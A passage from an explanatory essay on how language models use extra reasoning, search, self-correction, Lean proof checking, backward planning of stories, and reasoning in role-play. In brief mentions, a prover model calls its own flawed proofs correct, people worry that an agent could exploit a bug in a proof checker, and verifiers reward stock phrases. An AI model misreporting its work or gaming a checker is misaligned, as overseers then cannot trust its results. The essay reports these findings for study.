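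The network had also learned from its own searches during training. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such lasting changes to a model from extra computation that leaves it unchanged. The gap of 2,130 points measures only the effect of the extra computation.

Go suits search because the rules determine where each move leads and who has won at the end. Language models can search over written steps instead of moves. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes a method called Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes several next steps, evaluates each, drops the weak ones and backtracks when necessary. Yao and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method, tested GPT-4 on a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. For example, the player can use 4, 9, 10 and 13 to make (13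 − 9) × (10 − 4).

A single chain of thought solved 4% of the puzzles. When GPT-4 wrote 100 separate chains per puzzle, at least one was right for 49% of the puzzles. Tree search solved 74%. At each step, GPT-4 judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, and the search kept the five best partial calculations. Search therefore beat repeated sampling, even though the 49% assumes a perfect judge to pick out the right answer. Reasoning models can now do some of this within one long chain of thought, by trying a step, finding that it fails and going back.

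### Why checking can be easier than producing

GPT-4 could improve its own results on this puzzle because judging a partial calculation is easier than finding a full solution. Many other problems are also easier to check than to solve. You can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Multiplying two primes is much quicker than recovering them from their product. The work of checking a fully detailed proof grows roughly with its length, while the number of possible proofs grows exponentially.

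How much easier it is to check an answer than to find one depends on the claim. A filled-in grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short way to show that it has none. A chess move wins only if the player has an answer to every reply, so a checker may need to search nearly as much as the player did. Proofs in ordinary language leave out steps that the writer considers obvious. To judge whether a gap is harmless, a reader may have to work out the missing argument, which can be as hard as writing that part of the proof.

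Checking also helps less when the checker shares the writer's false beliefs, as a language model may when it reviews its own answer.

### Can a model correct its own work?

Wang and colleagues sort revision methods by where the feedback comes from. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. In Self-Debug, the system also runs the model's program, so the feedback can include information the model didn't have when it wrote the code.

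In early tests, models became less accurate when they revised their answers without outside feedback. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and improve their answers. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Some earlier studies had found gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model could often improve a wrong answer but couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong.

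If a model is right with probability p, fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, a review changes its accuracy by:

(1 − p) × f − p × s

A reviewer that fixes 40% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones raises accuracy by 17.5 percentage points if the model starts at 50%. If the model starts at 95%, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by almost 3 points, because so few mistakes are left to fix. A strong model therefore has to be very careful about changing its answers.

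Training can improve this balance. Kumar and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind found that a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.6% to 41.4%. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train it to correct itself. After this training, a second attempt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that some models can correct themselves but don't. He placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning were, on average, 64.5% less likely to correct the mistake when it appeared to be their own. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference. Tsui suggested that the models had seen few examples of writers correcting themselves, whereas reinforcement learning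 rewards models for recovering from errors.

In early 2026, self-checking still passed many wrong solutions to harder problems. Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried a DeepMind system called Aletheia on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. Aletheia writes a solution, criticises it and revises it, using Gemini for every stage. Experts graded 200 of the solutions that had passed its own checks and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question as Erdős had meant it. Some of the 13 repeated solutions already in the literature.

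### Proof search with a formal checker

A formal checker removes most doubt about whether a proof is valid. Lean, a proof assistant dating to 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026), is a program in which people or models write proofs as code. Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, which is much stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

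Lean can also guide a search, because it shows what remains to be proved after each step. The remaining goals are like a position in Go, and a proof step is like a move. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One possible step splits the problem into two goals, one for even n and one for odd n, and both are easy to prove. Another step is to try to prove that n² and n are both even, since the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean would accept this step as valid, but the proof can't be finished from there, because the new goals are false when n is 1. Because an exact verifier checks only whether each step is valid, the system also needs a learned estimate of which steps are promising.

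AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, learned to guide such searches through reinforcement learning. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it and a geometry program solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had nine hours. *Nature* published the work in November 2025, according to a timeline by the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes how later systems combine formal search with ordinary language. Aristotle, for example, proposes intermediate results informally before trying to prove them in Lean, and Hilbert repeatedly splits a difficult claim into smaller ones.

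The formal statement also has to mean what people think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem about subtraction might be true only for that reason. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) warns that code can pass Lean's checks without expressing the intended mathematics, and that AI agents now write it faster than people can read it. The system Theo tests its definitions by trying to prove other facts that should follow from them.

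### Judging proofs in ordinary language

Most proofs are still written in ordinary language, which only people and learned verifiers can judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and score it 1 if complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had a fatal one. A verifier trained only to match experts' scores could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the problems it listed. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems were real, which raised the rated quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96.

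They then trained a model to write proofs that the verifier would accept. When the model wrote and graded a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. They changed the training to reward accurate self-assessment too, so that admitting a flaw earned a higher reward than hiding it.

For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and had the verifier review each one 64 times. The model then rewrote the best proofs using the reviews, especially those that had found problems. The system repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. Unlike in best-of-n sampling, each round built on the last. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Repeated reviews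 catch only errors that the verifier finds at least some of the time.

### The Cohen–Lenstra result

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers that it had produced with a team of AI agents. The main one concerns number systems in which whole numbers can factor in more than one way. If √−5 counts as a whole number, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and neither version breaks down further. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted several statistics of these groups, including the average number of elements whose fifth power is the identity. The paper proves that this average is 2 for imaginary quadratic fields, the family that includes the example above.

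According to an article by the Chinese outlet 新智元, *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for three in 1971 but hadn't even shown that the average for five was finite.

Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that, according to DeepMind, a system of cooperating agents called Cogentic made the initial discovery and the later advances. Cogentic ran on an internal version of Gemini 4 and was guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, who also used Aletheia 2. DeepMind also said that Lean had accepted formal versions of the main theorems without added assumptions. It had not released the Lean code by 3 December, so nobody outside the company could yet repeat that check.

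杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reports on six papers from the previous week that Cogentic produced from the problem statements alone, without a mathematician. One gives a method for factoring large numbers with a much better guaranteed running time than any earlier method, though it is too slow for practical use.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* article in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasted the months of expert guidance behind this proof with the 377 results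 that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Alpöge chose the approach. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he identified a setting where they might work for the full problem. Claude supplied much of the technical argument, including how many times to repeat a central construction. Alpöge has said that Claude far outpaced him towards the end, and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics when he released the proof. A version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long.

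An earlier paper, from August 2026, divides the credit similarly. Its author is Claude, and it credits Claude with both the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work, while Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. The result also concerns the zeta function, and Anthropic explains that it was a by-product of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the result, and worked with another employee on a Lean version.

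The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the proof the day after its release, without anyone needing to read all 17 million lines. Experts had already carefully examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

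In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) used Claude Code to run his own checks on all 175,187 files. The checks finished without errors and showed that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Checkers can contain bugs, and AI models found several in Lean's core program and other checkers during 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls people worrying that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof, though he had not seen one do so without being asked. He wrote one of the checkers the volunteers used, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

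Unlike the AlphaGo Zero experiment, neither of these mathematical projects had a matching run without the checker or the mathematician, so they don't measure how much each contributed. The Riemann proof does show that a person working with a model can obtain a correct proof before fully understanding it.

Understanding the proof is a separate task, and Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with help from three AI systems. The second version, from 22 November, is 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright.

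## Can a model use hindsight as an author does?

Conan Doyle knew the solution to a Holmes story before he started writing, and if he thought of a better clue on the last page, he could go back and add it. A language model that writes straight through can do neither. It samples each token before writing what follows, and it can't change that token later. If the second paragraph mentions a locked window, that detail stays in the story even if the solution doesn't need it. Search lets a system return to an earlier step, but it usually still works forwards from the beginning.

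### The probability of a beginning, given the ending

In terms of probability, constructing a story backwards means sampling the earlier text conditional on the ending. Suppose a model writing forwards mentions mud on the gardener's boots in 10% of its murder stories. The gardener turns out to be the murderer in 60% of the stories with mud and 5% of those without. By Bayes' rule, the share of guilty-gardener stories that mention mud is:

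P(mud | gardener) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

A writer who has already settled on the gardener should therefore mention the mud far more often than one who doesn't yet know the ending.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, give the general form. If X is the text before a gap, Y the text after it and Z a passage that might fill it, then:

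P(Z | X, Y) = P(XZY) / Σ P(XZ′Y)

The sum runs over every passage Z′ that could go in the gap. The numerator is easy to compute for any one passage, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the whole text. The denominator is infeasible to compute, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ passages of 100 tokens.

Choosing one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem. The right probability for the next token z is proportional to a product:

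P(z | X, Y) ∝ P(z | X) × P(Y | X, z)

The model computes the first factor in its forward pass. The second factor is the probability that a story continuing with z will reach the ending Y. This probability depends on everything the model might write in between.

A system could write many stories forwards and keep those that end as required. In the example, the gardener is guilty in 10.5% of stories, so the system would need about ten attempts for each story it kept. If the ending had to include five independent details, each found in one story in ten, the system would need about 100,000 attempts per story kept.

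Putting the ending in the prompt takes much less computation. The ending is then available to every pass, and the network can estimate the second factor instead of calculating it, though only as well as its training allows. A model can also supply the ending itself. If it picks two primes in its chain of thought and multiplies them, the heroine of its story can factor the product at a glance, as a human author's heroine can.

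### Putting the ending first

A model can use an outline or a chain of thought to decide who the murderer is before it begins the story. It still writes the plan from left to right, but a plan is short, so the system can sample several and discard most of them.

*From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025), which tests whether models ask useful questions, generates its murder cases from the solution. The murderer has a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon, and each other suspect lacks one of these. Like Conan Doyle, the generator starts with the reason each innocent suspect is innocent. It expands the suspects' attributes into supporting details and evidence, then writes each suspect's first-person account.

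Training can also prepare a model to write towards an ending. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) trained models on texts with some later tokens copied to an earlier position. GPT-4 judged 100 stories from each model, and stories by the models trained this way reached a specified goal more often.

### Clues in generated detective stories

Knowing the murderer isn't enough to plant good clues. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, compare a gullible reader, who takes every clue at face value, with a brilliant one, who draws the best possible inference from the clues. In a fair mystery, the brilliant reader closes in on the murderer while the gullible reader suspects someone else. They proved that, for any reader:

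surprise + value of the clues ≤ intelligence gap

Surprise here means how much further the reader's beliefs are from the truth than a blind guess would be. The value of the clues is how much the brilliant reader learns from them, and the gap is how much less this reader learns. If the gap is zero, informative clues can't mislead. One person can enjoy both the surprise and the logic only by reading the clues naively at first and seeing what they meant once the solution is revealed.

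The researchers had each model write ten 25-paragraph stories, each with a murderer and a suspect who looks guilty. They simulated the gullible reader with OpenAI's o3-mini. To simulate a well-informed reader, they had the model finish each story many times from the same point and counted how often each suspect turned out guilty. In six of ten stories by Llama 3.3 70B and four of ten by GPT-4o, the informed reader had too little advantage over the gullible one for the story to count as fair. Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

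Twenty people also read some of these stories, along with stories by Agatha Christie and Conan Doyle, and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Stories | Fairness | Coherence | Enjoyment | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By language models | 2.77 | 2.99 | 2.65 | 3.44 |
| By Christie and Conan Doyle | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.21 | 3.32 |

The models surprised people about as often as the novelists did, but the models' solutions made less sense. None of the models compared was newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current ones may do better. Hindsight didn't guarantee that human authors' mysteries were fair either. In three of the six Holmes stories, but none of the five Christie stories, people guessed the culprit hardly more often than the gullible reader did.

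It is unclear how firmly the ending was fixed. The published prompts name the murderer at every paragraph, but the paper also counts how often each suspect turns out to be guilty, which would make little sense if the murderer were already set. The models also couldn't revise earlier paragraphs, and reasoning models lost their chain of thought before writing each new paragraph. The experiment therefore gave the models at most the advantage of knowing the ending, while Conan Doyle could also revise.

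Models also leave planted clues unexplained. In *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) addressed this by keeping a list, separate from the story, in which each entry has a setup, a trigger and a payoff. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the setup is a boot that disappears from Sir Henry's hotel. The trigger is the discovery that there is a hound and that the villain needed something carrying a scent. The payoff is the explanation that he used the boot to set the hound on Sir Henry. Before each new scene, the system checks which triggers have occurred and tells the model which payoffs to write.

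The researchers cut off summaries of real books just before a payoff and had models continue them. A continuation scored 1 if it implied the real payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted it. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.57 with an ordinary prompt and 0.91 with the list. The system gives the model the payoff, so this mostly confirms that a model can use a payoff once it is in the context. Models found it harder to recognise when a payoff was due. The list raised GPT-4.1 mini's detection rate from 58% to 70%, and that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 16% to 20%.

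### Filling gaps and rewriting drafts

Hu and colleagues trained a model to approximate the distribution that it can't calculate. Training pushes the model to fill a gap with each possible passage in proportion to P(XZY), so it learns to produce a range of plausible passages rather than only the most likely one. In their example, the text before the gap (X) is "The cat was hungry" and the text after it (Y) is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". A suitable middle (Z) is "She ate a mouse". Most of the computation happens during training, and the model can then fill new gaps quickly. However, a gap of one sentence is much shorter than the two hundred pages between a clue and its explanation.

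A model needs no special training to rewrite a finished draft. The whole draft is in its context, so it can write a new first page that fits the ending. An agent that edits files can insert a clue in chapter 3 and leave the other chapters alone, which is very close to what a novelist does. As with self-correction generally, the weak point is finding what needs to change, because the system has to identify that chapter 3 needs a clue. It also has to check that the new clue doesn't contradict anything in chapter 9.

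### Resampling by the probability of the whole text

A system can also revise its opening based on how the rest turned out, without anyone choosing an ending. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) do this by favouring texts to which the model assigns a high probability as a whole. They raise the probability of each complete text to a power, usually the fourth, and sample in proportion to the result.

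This differs from the common practice of favouring probable tokens one at a time, known as low-temperature sampling. Suppose a model starts with opening A 40% of the time, and A leads to only one possible text. It starts with opening B 60% of the time, and B leads to three texts with a probability of 20% each. Raising the probability of each opening to the fourth power reduces A's share to 16%. Raising the probability of each whole text to the fourth power increases it to 84%:

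0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.84

Nobody can compute such sums for real texts, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution when only relative probabilities are known. The system writes a block of 192 tokens. It picks a random position in the text so far, keeps everything before it and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts the new version with probability:

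A = min{1, [P(new)⁴ × q(old | new)] / [P(old)⁴ × q(new | old)]}

Here q is the chance of proposing one version when starting from the other, and including it corrects for any bias in the proposals. After ten such trials, the system adds another block. The cut can fall anywhere, so even the first sentence can still change.

On 500 MATH problems, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8% without a verifier or further training. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on considering whole texts. Reinforcement learning reached 78.5%. The method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as a single answer.

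The gain doesn't always carry over to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always taking the most probable token. Over the same problems, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

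Later versions try to use the effort better. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) cuts the text where the model was most uncertain about the next token, since a different choice there is more likely to change the argument. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates on uncertain passages. It describes a method by Ji and colleagues (2026) that writes trial continuations to estimate how good the text following a token is likely to be. This estimate is much like the second factor in the formula for writing towards an ending.

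None of this keeps the ending fixed when the opening changes. Replacing the first sentence discards everything that followed it, including the solution to the murder. High probability is also a doubtful goal for a mystery, because the most probable murderer is the one readers already suspect.

### Reasoning towards a known answer

A chain of thought is also text that connects two fixed points, the question and the answer. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write reasoning that makes the right answer probable. With ten labelled examples, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

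Zelikman and colleagues had used a simpler form of hindsight in 2022, in a method called STaR. A model attempts a set of questions, and the system keeps the reasoning that leads to correct answers. When the model fails, the system gives it the correct answer and has it write reasoning that leads there. The model then trains on the successful reasoning as if it had never seen the answer, and the cycle repeats. Hindsight lets the model learn from questions it couldn't solve without being given the answer. But the system checks only the final answer, so it can keep bad reasoning that reaches the correct one.

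The same process does harm when the answer is a guess. The AI writer janus has warned that an early attempt at an answer can turn the reasoning after it into rationalisation. Once a verdict is in the text, the model samples reasons conditional on it, and people who state a verdict first usually go on to defend it. Similarly, the best model in Xin's box-tracking test almost always carried on from a false line. Asking for the reasoning before the answer helps, and so does training that rewards a model for abandoning a bad start.

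Fiction writers often want rationalisation, but it carries the same risk. Conan Doyle knew how the story ended, but this gave him no cause to doubt Holmes's faulty reasoning about the bicycle tracks.

### What finished text can teach

A published mystery contains clues on page 3 that its author wrote to fit the ending on page 200. A model that guessed the ending early would predict page 3 better, so training rewards such guesses. This is an example of Yudkowsky's point that models have to predict, in a fixed number of steps, text that people polished for hours.

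Jan Kulveit, an AI-safety researcher, replied that we can't infer what a system will learn from how difficult its task is. People have a strong incentive to predict lottery numbers but still can't. A network will use its limited capacity where that improves predictions most, and working out a novelist's secret plan may take too much capacity for the few words it would help to predict.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' internal activity predicts coming events in the stories they write. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories with their reasoning modes off. The researchers divided each story into about twelve main events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes of the models' internal activity predicted the types of at least the next four events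 better than overall frequencies did, but they beat predictors given only the text so far just for the next event. The categories are broad, and a better probe might find more. So far, there is good evidence that these models prepare for the next event, but no evidence that they have already planned an ending.

Steve Newman made a related objection in *Process vs. Product*, when GPT-4 was the most advanced model. He wrote that GPT-4's training text probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Conan Doyle devised their plots. Instead of writing the next word, a writer often moves a chapter or goes back to prepare for a later scene, and readers can't see these steps in the finished book. Newman concluded that language models were a side track on the way to human-level intelligence. He also listed ways he might be wrong, including that models might learn to talk themselves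 through long tasks step by step. He doubted it, and thought they would still need training for each kind of task.

Reasoning models have largely overcome this objection in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning lets them discover a working process that nobody has shown them, and Mirtaheri's maze-solving models learned to backtrack in much the same way. Newman himself had described this approach, with AlphaGo as his example, but asked how anyone would score a million novels.

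*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) gives a partial answer by using finished novels to score a model's plans. The model reads an outline of the whole novel, notes on the story so far and a short synopsis of the next chapter, then writes a detailed plan for that chapter. A second, frozen model predicts the chapter the novelist actually wrote, and the planner is rewarded for how much its plan improves that prediction. The researchers used 30 books published in 2024 or later so that the models were unlikely to have seen them.

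People who worked in creative writing then compared new chapters written with and without such plans. They had an estimated 76.5% chance of preferring a chapter with a trained plan to one with no plan, and a 64.7% chance of preferring it to one with an untrained plan. Each estimate rests on about twenty comparisons, so the figures are imprecise. The researchers left out the novelists' own chapters because judges in early trials almost always preferred them.

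## Does more reasoning make a simulated character abler or more convincing?

Readers preferred the chapters that a model wrote from a trained plan, but a better chapter needn't contain a cleverer character. As with Aristotle's astronomy, a change that makes a character abler can also make the portrayal less faithful. Suppose a user asks a gruff old sea captain, played by a language model, how to find his ship's longitude. After pages of reasoning, the model may get the method right but explain it in numbered steps, like a textbook, which would make the captain less convincing even though his navigation had improved.

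Experiments on reasoning and role-play have mostly measured fidelity, while experiments on expert characters have mostly measured ability.

### Thinking before speaking in character

Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested 24 models on six role-play benchmarks under three conditions. In the first, a model answered directly in character. In the second, it wrote a chain of thought before answering. The third used models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

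Seventeen of the models took the tests both with and without a chain of thought. Their scores tended to fall on four benchmarks and rise on two:

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Usual effect of a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR | Choose the motive behind a character's action | Correct choices | Lower |
| SocialBench | Answer questions about a character and recall a conversation | Correct choices or exact matches | Lower |
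| HPD | Reply as Harry Potter | Word overlap with a reference reply | Lower |
| CharacterEval | Reply as one of 77 characters, in Chinese | Learned verifier | Lower |
| InCharacter | Answer a personality questionnaire in character | A language model sorts the replies | Higher |
| RoleBench | Answer general and character-specific questions | Word overlap with a reference reply | Higher |

The effect varied across benchmarks and models. On CroSS-MR, the largest Qwen2.5 model chose the right motive 62.9% of the time when it answered directly and 48.8% of the time after a chain of thought. On CharacterEval, chain of thought lowered the same model's score from 3.21 to 3.10 but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 2.52 to 2.58.

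To find out why scores fell, the researchers read 50 cases from each benchmark in which a chain of thought had made Qwen2.5-7B do worse. Their explanations were that reasoning while playing the part takes the model's attention away from the part, and that the orderly, formal style of reasoning carries over into the character's speech. Both are plausible, but they are based on the failures of one small model, and nobody tested them by changing one factor at a time.

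Judging fidelity is also partly a matter of taste. When GPT-4 Turbo played the pirate Jack Sparrow and was told that someone had stolen his ship, its direct reply began, "Not stolen, mate—temporarily misplaced." Its reply after a chain of thought said that the ship had gone off on an adventure and added, "I'll just steal her back." The researchers preferred the first reply, but a fan of the films might well choose the second.

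Word overlap is a particularly poor measure of how clever a character's replies are. Suppose the reference reply for a detective is "You came by the early train". The reply "You came by the late train" shares five of the six words and is wrong. "You left home at dawn" shares only one word, although it may be as good a deduction. Scores on the two benchmarks that rely on overlap also moved in opposite directions. The drop in the CroSS-MR score is harder to dismiss, because each question has one accepted answer.

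The models trained to reason generally did badly at role-play. Several were distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's output, and these did worse than the models they started from. But distillation also taught them to write like DeepSeek-R1, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from reasoning for longer.

### One model with four amounts of reasoning

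Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, came closer to isolating the amount of reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B to imitate a reasoning model's thoughts and replies, then ran the model with its reasoning handled in four ways: suppressed, limited to a short fixed passage, left alone, or forced to continue by replacing the token that would have ended it with a word such as "wait". CharacterBench uses a learned verifier to score how consistent and lifelike a character is, while SocialBench, as used here, consists mostly of multiple-choice questions.

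| Reasoning | CharacterBench | SocialBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49 | 59.2 |
| Short | 3.51 | 59.9 |
| Normal | 3.57 | 61.1 |
| Forced to continue | 3.05 | 61.5 |

Some reasoning helped slightly on both tests. Forcing the model to reason for longer barely changed its SocialBench average but made its characters much less consistent. Their score for remembering what they had said earlier fell from 3.81 to 2.59, and their human-likeness score fell from 2.68 to 2.14.

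The SocialBench subscores hint that forced reasoning may make a character less faithful but abler. With forced reasoning, the model did worse on questions about the character's knowledge (80.6 to 76.1) and style (69.2 to 65.3), but better at understanding situations (43.8 to 46.4) and recalling long conversations (52.6 to 60.8). Recognising humour and sarcasm doesn't fit this pattern, since it also has right answers but its score fell from 67.7 to 59.0. The model had also never learned to use an inserted "wait", so a model trained to reason at length might stay in character better.

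Most of the benefit came from training rather than from reasoning at the time of the reply. An otherwise similar model trained on the original dialogues, without a reasoning model's output, scored 3.19 on CharacterBench. The distilled model scored 3.57 when it reasoned and 3.49 when its reasoning was suppressed, so about four-fifths of the improvement remained without reasoning.

### Training a model to reason in character

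If ordinary reasoning distracts a model from its part, the model could learn to reason as the character would. Tang's group calls its version Role-Aware Reasoning. The larger reasoning model writes training examples from a prompt with repeated reminders of the character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motives. The smaller model then learns from pairs of good and bad examples to reason factually in scenes that call for analysis and more personally in vivid ones. This raised the CharacterBench average from 3.57 to 3.69 and the SocialBench average from 61.1 to 65.4. Without the reminders, the human-likeness score dropped from 2.78 to 2.30.

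Role-Aware Reasoning teaches by example, whereas *Character-R1*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses reinforcement learning. Before replying, the model must choose which of ten aspects of the character, such as knowledge, worldview or emotion, matters most at that moment and describe it. It is rewarded for choosing the expected aspect, for a description close to the reference, and for a reply that shares words with a reference reply. Qwen2.5-7B's scores rose from 3.73 to 3.83 on CharacterBench and from 72.7 to 76.9 on SocialBench. The 650 training examples came from CharacterBench, so the gain on SocialBench is better evidence that the method works on new material.

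Reinforcement learning often has a model write several replies to one prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. This can reward bad acting. Suppose four replies get style scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, when the model usually manages 0.6 for this character, with a standard deviation of 0.2. All four are out of character, yet a reply that scores 0.2 is one standard deviation above the group's mean and earns a reward. Measured against the character's own history, it earns a penalty:

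(0.2 − 0.6) / 0.2 = −2

*CRPO*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), therefore grades the two qualities separately. It judges how well a reply handles the task against the other replies in its group, and judges the reply's style against the character's past scores. It also adds to each group one reply written without the character description, as an example of what to avoid. In one test, Xiaoming, a struggling young woman, had said she got no holidays, and a user told her that her schedule was surely flexible. A model trained by a rival method agreed with the user, while the CRPO model repeated that she had no holidays.

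CRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on CharacterBench from 3.70 to 4.04, compared with 3.83 for the standard method and 3.87 for Claude Opus 4. It also raised Qwen3-8B's score on SocialBench from 76.9 to 80.2. With CRPO, the characters remembered more and contradicted themselves less, but their human-likeness score fell from 3.45 to 3.30 and their engagement score from 3.27 to 3.13.

None of these gains shows how much the reasoning itself contributed, because training changed too. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without reasoning, using the same reinforcement learning method. In the reasoning version, the model reads the situation, works out how the character would feel about it, and then decides what the character would naturally do, even if that is impulsive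 or unwise. The model scored higher with reasoning on all three benchmarks, but the gains ranged from clear to negligible: 44.7 to 47.7 on CoSER, 3.16 to 3.33 on CharacterEval, and 3.73 to 3.75 on CharacterBench.

The trained model's improvement on the CoSER average came from more humanlike behaviour and a better, more consistent story. Its score on character fidelity, one of the average's four parts, barely changed, at 37.5 against 37.4 for the original model. Two other small models did improve on character fidelity, by about four points each.

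When Xu and colleagues asked larger models to reason in these steps without extra training, Llama 3.3 70B improved by 4.2% on CharacterBench, but Qwen2.5-14B fell from 3.77 to 3.68. They also noticed during training that the learned verifier kept giving high scores to stock phrases and gestures that would suit almost any character. To counter this, their method measures how much the character description changes the model's uncertainty about each token. When a reply succeeds, the model learns more from the tokens whose uncertainty changed most.

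Knowing more about the character may help as much as reasoning for longer. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow how characters change over a novel. One question asks what Harry Potter would do if a former bully asked for his help ten years later. In the reference answers, he refuses early in the series, hesitates in the middle and agrees towards the end. All six models did best when their prompt described how the character had changed up to the chapter being tested, scoring 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100 higher than with the next-best kind of background material. A language model scored each reply by how closely it matched the reference for that stage, so a reply that made Harry wiser than the reference did would lose marks.

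### Asking for a genius

A well-known anecdote suggests that a character's intelligence depends on what the user asks for. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells it from a September 2022 essay by janus. A user asked a GPT model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. The proposed explanation is that the model was continuing a text that contained the question rather than trying to answer it, and in many such texts the next speaker gets the answer wrong. Describing the speaker as super-smart made a smart answer more likely.

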